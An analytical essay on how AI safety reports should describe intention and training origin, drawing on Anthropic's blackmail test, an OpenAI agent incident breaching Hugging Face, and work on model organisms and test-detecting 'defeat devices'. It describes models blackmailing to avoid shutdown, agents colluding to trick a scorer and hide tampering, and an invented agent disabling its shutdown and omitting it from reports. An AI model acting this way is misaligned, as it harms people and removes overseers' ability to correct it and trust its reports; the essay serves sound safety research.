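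The disadvantage of ignoring intention is that agents A and B may behave very differently in future. Agent B writes its false sentence whether or not anyone is checking, so evaluators can find the problem, and developers can train the model differently and confirm that it is gone. Smith and colleagues say much the same about flattery, which developers can measure and probably reduce without knowing whether the model means to deceive anyone.

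Agent A lies only when it expects the lie to work. If it recognises an audit, it may report honestly throughout and get a perfect score. If developers penalise only the lies they catch, it may learn to tell lies that are harder to catch. This makes scheming dangerous, and it means that a low rate of misrepresentation is least reassuring for the systems people worry about most.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by using an audit to find false reports, then repeating those situations with different payoffs and a better-informed manager. If the agent gives false reports only when they are likely to work and benefit it, the hypothesis that it intends to mislead the manager will predict its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it is acting out of habit. But this procedure starts with a false report, so it would miss an agent that behaved well throughout the audit. To catch that agent,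 evaluators would also have to vary how likely the agent is to think it is being checked.

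## If training explains a behaviour, could the model still have intended it?

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a coding agent meant to mislead its manager, and the developer then traces the behaviour to stories in the agent's training data. Should the evaluator withdraw the conclusion? The same question applies to the blackmail threats that Anthropic reported in 2025, which its Claude models made in a fictional test. In May 2026, the company said it believed the behaviour came from internet text about evil AIs.

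### The test and its results

In the main version of the test in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a model plays Alex, an AI that oversees email at an invented company. It can learn from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody tells the model to blackmail him, but the researchers tried to rule out its other options. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive is unreachable, and that Kyle's likely successors agree with him. The researchers also prompt the model to deliberate before acting. Fortune (2025) reported that, in an earlier version, the testers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

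Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs when it had the goal of serving American interests and was about to be replaced by a model with different goals. When it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities, the rate was 86%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the same change reduced the rate from 80% to zero. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models they tested blackmailed anyone.

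These rates don't measure how often Claude would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models, including Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. They also put the important facts close together, which they acknowledge may have encouraged the model to use the affair simply because it was in the story. The 96% figure is the share of runs of a single prompt, though The Jerusalem Post described it as misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios".

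Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". It cited their written reasoning, in which some models weighed the ethical objections and went ahead.

### What Anthropic said a year later

The Anthropic technical post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for unwanted behaviour in Claude. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Other training, such as training for greater capability, might have produced it as a side effect. Or it might have come from pretraining and not been removed by safety training.

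Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation accounts for most of the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had used ordinary chats without tools, so it did little to prepare Claude for running an email account. They hypothesize that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. They say it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

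News reports quoted Anthropic as calling "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" the "original source" of the behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives* attributes the sentence to a post on X. The sentence is in neither the technical blog post nor the shorter public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, and it leaves out the gap in safety training, which is half of the explanation in those posts.

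News outlets reported the claim with different degrees of caution. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that the responses "may have originated" in training data. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) called the misbehaviour "primarily the result of" training on such text, though it also quoted the words "most likely". The Next Web (2026) dropped the word "original" from the quotation. It then suggested that, on one reading, a learned pattern had matched the test, which was not mysterious in the way a model with genuine goals would be.

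Omitting "original" from "the original source" matters a little, because the original source of a behaviour can be an early cause that led to a goal, which then led to the behaviour, whereas "the source" sounds like the whole explanation. "Learned", "caused by" and "responsible for" all leave open whether Claude had a goal when it wrote the threat. Kutasov and colleagues don't deny that it had one, and they introduce their three explanations as possible reasons why Claude 4 "chose to blackmail". No study seems to have measured whether the news reports changed readers' opinions about what Claude intended.

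### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of additional training. One used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and stories about AIs that behave well. The table shows how often models misbehaved with and without the additional training. The first three rows are averages across the blackmail test and two others, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, so they can't be compared with the 96% for Opus 4.

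| Additional training | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | 3% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs (blackmail only) | 65% | 19% |

Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't show that bad stories caused it. The advice chats reduced misbehaviour too, and nobody would infer from this that Claude had learned blackmail from bad advice columns.

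The experiments with stories also lacked a comparison that would show what made the stories work. In the first, the researchers compared a model trained on stories about good AIs with one that skipped this stage. They didn't report a version trained on equally long stories about, for example, honest accountants, and they say they are uncertain which features of the stories matter.

There is better evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. Models given only pretraining and a little fine-tuning on general chats blackmailed in over 60% of runs. Full post-training therefore wasn't needed to produce the behaviour, although the chats came from one of Anthropic's production training runs and may have carried some of its influence. Anthropic also put a smaller model through a reduced version of its later training, and misbehaviour fell only slightly. But this version concentrated on safety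 data, so the result doesn't rule out that training for other abilities, such as coding, made the problem worse in Claude 4.

Even if the behaviour came from pretraining, it need not have come from stories about evil AIs. The internet also contains thrillers about human blackmailers, news of office scandals and essays arguing that a rational AI would resist being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues' most relevant evidence comes from changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, though the rate was still quite high. This suggests that the model's expectations about the character affected its behaviour, but it doesn't show which texts those expectations came from.

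Researchers could test whether stories about evil AIs lead models to blackmail people by pretraining two models, one without any such text and the other without an equal amount of unrelated fiction. If the first model blackmailed less often than the second, the stories would be a likely cause. This would be expensive with a model as capable as Claude, and a much smaller one might not be capable of blackmail.

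Later Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. According to the public post, every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports in a footnote that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate is well under 1% but not quite zero, and that newer models may have encountered information about the test in pretraining. Anthropic pretrained Haiku 4.5 before publishing the test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models it trained on scenarios like the test. So no released model with a perfect score is clearly free of both pretraining exposure to the test and training on similar scenarios.

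The cleanest result comes from an experimental version of Sonnet 4 trained on advice chats. The model was pretrained before the test was published, and the chats looked nothing like the test. Kutasov and colleagues say in their summary that this training reduced misbehaviour to zero, while their detailed results imply about 1%. Both figures are impressive, but they measure how well the training worked and don't show where the behaviour came from.

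A good score on these tests doesn't rule out other misbehaviour either. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new kinds of misbehaviour by more recent models from several companies, again in simulations.

### Does an origin in text rule out a goal?

The Next Web suggests that if Anthropic is right about the stories, Claude needed no goal, because it was only predicting the next words in a familiar plot.

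This argument would apply to everything a language model does, because all of it has some origin in training. If learning a behaviour from text meant that the behaviour had no goal, Claude would have no goal when it finds and fixes a bug in a program. Someone could accept that conclusion, but it would not depend on what Anthropic discovered about science fiction.

People also learn from stories. A man who gets the idea of blackmailing his boss from a film still means to blackmail him. In Malle's terms, the film is part of the causal history of his reasons and doesn't replace them. So "it learned this from stories" is compatible with "it did this to avoid being shut down". The comparison doesn't show that Claude had reasons, since we know that people have goals but can't assume that a model does.

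A behaviour's origin in training can still weaken the evidence that the model had a goal. If models tend to produce threats whenever a prompt resembles a story about a cornered AI, then a threatening email is weak evidence of what the model was trying to achieve. The reasoning it writes beforehand is weak evidence too, because cornered AIs in fiction also explain their plans. An evaluator who relied only on the email and the reasoning should become less confident that the model had a goal, but not confident that it had none.

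Lynch and colleagues ask whether a model made an ordinary mistake or understood that its operator wanted something else and pursued its own goal anyway. To decide, they consider what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They can examine all of this without knowing which texts the model learned from.

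### A copied plot, a character's goal or the model's own

"Claude blackmailed Kyle because of science fiction" can mean at least three things. Claude may have reproduced a familiar plot, and made the threat because threats come next in such stories. It may have adopted the character of an AI that wants to survive, and worked out what that character would do. Or training may have given the model itself a goal of avoiding replacement, which it would also pursue in other roles.

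Literal copying is unlikely, because no existing story contains Kyle's emails. The model could still have followed a familiar plot and filled in the names, but some of the results don't fit that explanation well. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 didn't threaten Kyle but told his wife about the affair, pretending to be an automated security system, so that he would have to deal with a personal crisis instead of the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company, reasoning that Kyle might lose his job over the scandal. We would expect a system with a goal to take different actions for the same purpose, although a model that was only telling a story could do so too if it were flexible enough.

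No model blackmailed Kyle in the control runs, which removed the threat and the conflict. This could be because the models had nothing to gain, which would count against copying. But a model that was only continuing a story would also have had no reason to add blackmail, because removing the threat and the conflict also removed the plot.

Several results suggest that the goal belonged to a character. In a related test, Opus 4 could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its assigned goal. The researchers gave it eight goals, in four pairs of opposites, and it leaked documents under every one, in 2% to 84% of runs. A model with a firm goal of its own would be unlikely to act on opposite goals so readily. The effect of the name "Claude" also fits this reading, as does a gap that Kutasov and colleagues found between models' answers about Claude's beliefs and their answers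 about their own. That gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

The best evidence that Opus 4 had a goal of its own is that it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal to protect. Anthropic is unsure why, but suspects some combination of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The model may also have been playing a character, since AIs in fiction often want to survive without anyone telling them to.

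Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. If it had knowingly been writing fiction, we might expect the opposite. But Opus 4 made these statements itself, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Saying the situation was real could even have been part of playing the character.

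Researchers could tell the three readings apart by changing one part of the test at a time. The table shows what each reading predicts about attempts to avoid the shutdown.

| Change to the test | Copied plot | Character's goal | Model's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email mentions that Kyle can no longer stop the shutdown | Blackmail continues | Blackmail stops | Blackmail stops |
| The AI is a different character, known for accepting replacement | Attempts may stop, as the plot has changed | Attempts stop | Attempts continue |
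| The model could avoid the shutdown by changing a setting during routine maintenance | No attempt | Attempts continue if the character is the same | Attempts continue |

The first change is a form of the functional test of intention, so researchers would again need many versions, in case a new email suggests a new plot. They should also use models that haven't read about the blackmail test, because a model that has might recognise Kyle and behave well whatever its goals.

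Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the model is also a matter of degree. If a model tried to avoid replacement in only one kind of story, we would naturally ascribe the goal to the character. But if it did so as Claude, as Alex and as a nameless coding tool, it would be hard to say why the goal should not count as the model's own.

### When researchers install the behaviour themselves

Anthropic observed the blackmail first and then looked for its origin. Researchers who build a model organism already know the origin of its behaviour because they created that behaviour themselves. In that case, people may be tempted to make the opposite inference, that a model trained to deceive must be deceiving on purpose.

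Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, show that knowing where a behaviour came from may reveal little about the model's reasons for it. They trained versions of a Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. They also trained and tested the models on matching questions without the relevant detail, to make sure the bias depended on it. They can therefore say with some confidence that their training produced the bias, whereas Anthropic can't be as confident about the influence of science fiction.

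But they trained the models only to choose an answer, without teaching them any reasoning. When they later asked the models to think step by step, some used the patient's characteristics in their reasoning more often than others. The training explains a biased answer whether the model is treating the patient's sex as evidence or acting on a habit separate from its reasoning.

Knowing a behaviour's origin lets researchers check whether a detection method works, because they know what it should find, but this check is less straightforward than it sounds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They installed each quirk with seven different training methods and adjusted the training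 so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

The researchers then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activity. Success varied greatly with the training method, but no one method made every quirk easiest to find with every tool. Quirks were often harder to find when they had been mixed into the model's original training instead of added afterwards, and usually harder still when the model had learned them from another model's outputs. A tool that finds deception in a specially trained model might therefore be detecting traces of the special training, and might miss a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training.

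The training can also damage a model in ways that affect what evaluators conclude about its reasons. Wang and colleagues compared two of the cake models that showed the quirk equally often, and found that one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Other researchers trained a set of models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one of these gave no explanation when asked why it had made its choice. An evaluator might think such a model is hiding its reasons, or has none, when it has only lost the ability to explain itself.

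Models that had kept more of their general abilities were often easier to examine with one of the tools. For the bias about women, however, a similar tool revealed less in models that had stayed better at conversation. These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities makes its quirks easier or harder to find. But they are a good reason to install a behaviour in several ways before drawing general conclusions from it.

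Researchers could use the same approach to check tests of intention. They could reward one model whenever it writes "All tests passed" and another only when a simulated manager believes a false report. Both would be "trained to deceive", but a good test should detect an intention to mislead more often in the second model. It would not have to detect one every time, because the second model might just learn which sentences usually earn the reward.

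## How should safety reports describe intention and origin?

Most people learn about a model's behaviour second-hand, from a system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks), an incident report, or a news story based on one of these. Such accounts can lead some readers to see a plan where there was none, and others to dismiss a real hazard because the behaviour was "only training".

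Either mistake can mislead developers about what to fix. Developers who imagine a plan may search for a hidden goal when they should be correcting a badly designed reward. If they are told that a behaviour is "only training", they may think nothing needs fixing, even though a model is likely to repeat behaviour that training rewarded.

Something like the second mistake appeared in the press in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It cited OpenAI's statement that the models had not acted with malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But someone can intend no harm and still know they are breaking in. The main independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation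 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), later reported that agents had often written in their reasoning that what they were doing was not intended.

### When is "believed" the right word?

The test gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to exploit to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. For many of the programs this was impossible, though the test's makers had not intended that. Some agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so these agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make it look as if they had obtained the flags by exploiting the weaknesses.

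METR explains this by saying that the agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. This short explanation also fits other things they did, such as warning newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their own task. A description of the real scoring system could not replace it, because the check the agents were trying to pass did not exist. A writer who refused to say "believed" would have to describe some internal state that represented the check and guided the agents' actions, which is roughly what a follower of Dennett means by "believed".

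Other mental words imply more than is needed to explain the behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for other agents, and METR writes that their reasoning often reflected "substantial peer altruism". At least one agent described such an act as altruistic. But some of these agents had concluded that their own chance of passing was close to zero, so they thought they were giving up little. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings. These facts may explain the behaviour without supposing that the agents cared about one another.

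One way to choose between such words is to ask what the agents would have done if the word did not apply. If they had not believed in the check, they would presumably have submitted their flags. It is much harder to say how an altruistic agent would have acted differently from one that had simply learned to collaborate.

### Two accounts of why the agents attacked

METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

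Part of the evidence for this comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tag every reason the agents expressed for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
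| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so the table does little to show that one motive mattered more than the other. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled each agent's main motive, giving the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%, but METR says the two were often hard to tell apart. A better argument for METR's conclusion is that the agents could already calculate their flags, and many were confident that their task was impossible, so stolen answers would have been of limited use to them.

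METR acknowledges these weaknesses, saying that it had no time to inspect the tags carefully and that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have made the act sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

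The wording does not consistently follow these warnings. The table's heading refers to "apparent reasoning", which describes what the transcripts contain, but the caption says the agents had "a variety of motives". A section title states that agents "knew" the attack was out of scope. The investigators checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, though they found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. The main findings also give a general inclination to help "peers" as a reason for joining, but only 21 of the 100 agents received that tag. Other tags, such as shared infrastructure, may cover some of the same motive.

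In a technical report published at the same time, OpenAI gave a different motive, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which it defines as finding an unintended way to earn reward without completing the task as the evaluation's designers meant. The definition is useful because readers can apply it without deciding what an agent wanted. The claim that the agents were looking for solutions needs separate evidence, and METR's analysis suggests that this claim is at best incomplete.

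The difference matters for prevention because removing solutions from the internet would not stop agents that are trying to learn how to fool a grader. To find out which motive was stronger, researchers could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment, giving some agents the scorer's code and others a set of worked solutions. If the attacks stopped only among agents given the scorer's code, METR's account would be more plausible. At the time of METR's report, nobody could run this experiment on the model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

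### Whose intention, and whose goal?

OpenAI writes in its introduction that "the actions of the models were unintended". This most naturally means that OpenAI did not intend them, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the models acted by accident, which would contradict the rest of the report.

The phrase "no malicious intent" is ambiguous in the same way. Fortune used it about the models, while Hugging Face's chief executive used it about OpenAI in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can be innocent of an attack that its agents carried out deliberately, so a report should name the party whose intention it describes.

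OpenAI's report also uses "goal" in two ways. It says that the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", and later that messages from other agents caused models "to deviate from their goal". The first goal was probably to get a passing score, and the second to solve the task as OpenAI intended. The two should have had separate names in the report, because the incident consisted of agents pursuing the first at the expense of the second.

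METR takes a more systematic approach in a June 2026 progress report, which charts incidents on two scales and gives a question for each (METR, 2026). For "overreach", the question is how far beyond the user's intended scope the agent "knowingly" went. For "deceptiveness", it is what steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users and erasing evidence. Separate scales help because an agent can go far beyond its task openly, or hide a small mistake. However, both questions require a judgement about the agent's state of mind. An agent that deletes a log while tidying a folder has erased evidence, but whether this counts as deceptiveness depends on why it deleted the log.

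### What the reports say about training

The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into which "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. METR's August investigation covered only which motives were involved. OpenAI's report is the main source on how training and deployment produced them.

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning of models from earlier training runs. In one training task, an agent had to re-create a hidden program, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that agents in one of these runs increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch.

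The report usually distinguishes what OpenAI found from what it suspects. For example, it says OpenAI "believes" agents began to improvise message boards because training with an official collaboration tool had rewarded working together. But a rise in cheating during training doesn't show how much the earlier rewards contributed to the attack in July. OpenAI could test this by training a similar model without rewarding cheating and giving it the same impossible tasks. Even a clear result wouldn't show what the July agents were trying to achieve.

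### Advice on wording

Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to avoid unwarranted mentalistic language, and Freire and colleagues recommend calibrated descriptions of specific capacities. A system card following this advice would report that a model found a planted security flaw in 30 of 100 attempts, rather than that it "understands" security. Freire and colleagues are also concerned that ordinary verbs, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", may encourage readers to imagine a speaker. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals people have specified, to avoid implying that the system has human-like intentions.

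Another approach is to define a behaviour so that intention plays no part in the definition. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, does this for models that behave differently when someone is testing them. A model contains a "defeat device" if it meets three conditions:

1. Some measurable feature of the input is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
2. The model's outputs change systematically with this feature, and neither the model nor its operators have declared that they do.
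3. As a result, the model scores better in tests than in use on the test's stated criterion.

If φ is the score on that criterion, the third condition is

average φ in tests − average φ in use ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.

Ferrara records the origin of the behaviour separately from its description, as "engineered" if an operator put it there and "emergent" if it arose from training without anyone installing it. An evaluator can therefore report the behaviour before knowing where it came from and add the origin later without changing the description.

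The term "defeat device" is less neutral than its definition. Ferrara took it from vehicle emissions law, partly because it implies wrongdoing. Volkswagen's test-detecting software made the term famous, and readers who remember that Volkswagen cheated may imagine a similar plan behind an emergent defeat device, although the definition does not require a plan.

It is unclear how much wording affects readers. Freire and colleagues base their point about "says" on a theory of grammar, and concede that grammar may only strengthen a tendency people already have. The earlier experiments with "Dr. A.I." and with metaphors in a news story tested related wording on readers and found little or no overall effect. Neither experiment used a safety report or asked whether a system had meant to do something. They therefore don't show that the advice is useless, but they give little reason to expect that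 changing the verbs will be enough.

### Four separate statements

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis of the evidence, and it is untested. A report on a model's behaviour would make four statements and keep them apart:

1. What the system did, and in how many runs out of how many.
2. Which prompt, tools and goal it had, and who set the goal.
3. What is known, what is inferred and what is unknown about its training history.
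4. Which interpretation the writers favour, which rivals remain, and which test would separate them.

A safety report should first describe the behaviour in words that someone could check against a transcript. If an agent's written reasoning matters, the report can quote it as something the agent wrote and leave open whether it reflects what produced the behaviour. The report should also give its criterion for counting a case. METR found that at least 20% of agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

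Measured compliance rates also depend on which model is the judge. In Fogliato and colleagues' audit of deception, GPT-5.5 judged 82% of its own conversations compliant, against 64% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Opus 4.7 reversed the order, judging 80% of GPT-5.5's conversations compliant and 97% of its own. Even when only the conversations were regenerated and every setting stayed the same, GPT-5.5's rate varied between 82% and 87%. A three-point improvement in honesty reported in a system card may therefore be noise.

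Readers need the second statement to judge how far they can generalise. In OpenAI's tests, the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. Readers who didn't know this might greatly overestimate the risk from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But ignoring the danger would be just as wrong, because developers and their customers also run agents on long, difficult tasks in other settings.

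Separating "known" from "inferred" in the third statement helps keep others from repeating a plausible story about training as fact. The statement should also say what is unknown, even when that is embarrassing. If a developer is withholding details, the report should say so, as METR did in noting that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained.

Words such as "wanted", "believed" and "schemed" belong mainly in the fourth statement, where a writer can use them freely because rival interpretations appear alongside. A reader who rejects the writer's interpretation can still accept the other three statements, and a developer who learns something new about training can revise the third without rewriting the first.

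### Rewriting "the model schemed to avoid shutdown"

This sentence makes several claims at once. It says that the model acted against a shutdown, that it did so in order to keep running, that it hid what it was doing, and that it adapted its behaviour to succeed. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. Here is how a full entry might look, with invented details:

- Observed: In 14 of 200 runs (7%), the agent disabled a scheduled program that would have shut it down. In 9 of those 14 runs, its final report did not mention this. Two people checked every case against the command log. In another 200 runs without a scheduled shutdown, the agent disabled no scheduled programs.
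- Conditions: The testers told the agent to move a customer database and to "finish the job whatever happens". It had full control of the computer. A note in its files said that the shutdown would take place before the job was likely to be done. Nobody told the agent to leave the shutdown program alone.
- Training history: The developer knows that it rewarded the agent for completing long programming tasks. It infers from a sample of training records that some rewarded runs involved getting round interruptions. It does not know whether the pretraining text included stories about AIs that resist shutdown.
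- Interpretation: The testers think that the agent most likely disabled the program to finish the job. It may instead have been trying to keep itself running, or have treated the program as a fault to repair. To separate these, the testers will repeat the runs with a second agent ready to take over the job, and then with a shutdown scheduled for after the job is done.

An agent that wanted only to finish the job should usually accept the shutdown in both new versions, while one that wanted to keep running should resist in both. An agent that treats the program as a fault might also disable it in both, so the testers would need another version in which the note explains that the shutdown is deliberate and who ordered it. The missing lines in the 9 reports need a separate test, since an agent may leave out a step because it seems minor. The testers could ask each agent whether it had changed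 any scheduled programs.

A one-sentence summary could read: "An agent was told to finish a job whatever happened, and in 7% of test runs it disabled its scheduled shutdown, most likely to complete the job, though the testers have not ruled out that it was trying to keep itself running." This is more than six times as long as the original. If a headline has room for only a few words, "AI agent disabled its shutdown in tests" is better than "AI schemed to avoid shutdown", because it leaves out the motive instead of guessing it.

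Some claims about purpose don't need qualification, even in a short summary. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarised the Hugging Face findings for the public and wrote that agents had worked together "to trick the scorer into accepting cheats". The agents' messages, their reasoning and days of tampering all support that claim. Their reason for attacking Hugging Face in particular is less certain, so a summary should keep METR's "seemed" there.

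### When should readers learn about the training?

A report that leaves out a model's origin can seriously mislead readers. If researchers deliberately trained a model to resist shutdown, a reader who isn't told will think the result applies to ordinary models. Report writers should therefore disclose such training in the first sentence of any summary, along with any important safeguards that testers had switched off.

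But a fuller account of training may affect how readers interpret the behaviour if it comes first. OpenAI's introduction describes the break-in in one sentence, then calls the agents' actions "a byproduct" of attempts to solve the evaluations before it gives any details. This could make the details sound like a malfunction. METR, by contrast, describes the agents' cooperation and concealment at length, and only later explains that the safeguards against hacking were off for GPT-5.6 Sol and that the main model was a research model OpenAI had not intended to release. A reader who stopped after METR's main findings could be more alarmed than one who read on.

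We don't know how strong these effects of order are. In the irony experiment, everyone learned before reading whether the speaker was an AI, so it could not show whether learning this afterwards would have made less difference.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by initially withholding some information from the people who assess the transcripts, while still giving the public all of it. As in blind grading by automated judges, assessors could first see only the behaviour and the conditions, and write down what they think the system was trying to do and how confident they are. They would then learn the training history and answer again. The published report would include both sets of answers.

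Suppose that eight of ten assessors first think the agent was trying to keep itself running, but only three still think so after learning that training had rewarded it for getting round interruptions. Readers given both counts could see how much the training history affected the verdict and judge whether it deserved that much weight. It might, if the rewarded runs closely resembled the test. The same change would be hard to justify if the assessors had learned only that the model "was trained with reinforcement learning", which is true of most current models.

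This procedure won't always be possible, because assessors would recognise a famous incident and the prompt may reveal that the model is a research prototype. In those cases, evaluators can still ask assessors to record their interpretation of each transcript before they read anyone else's, including the developer's.
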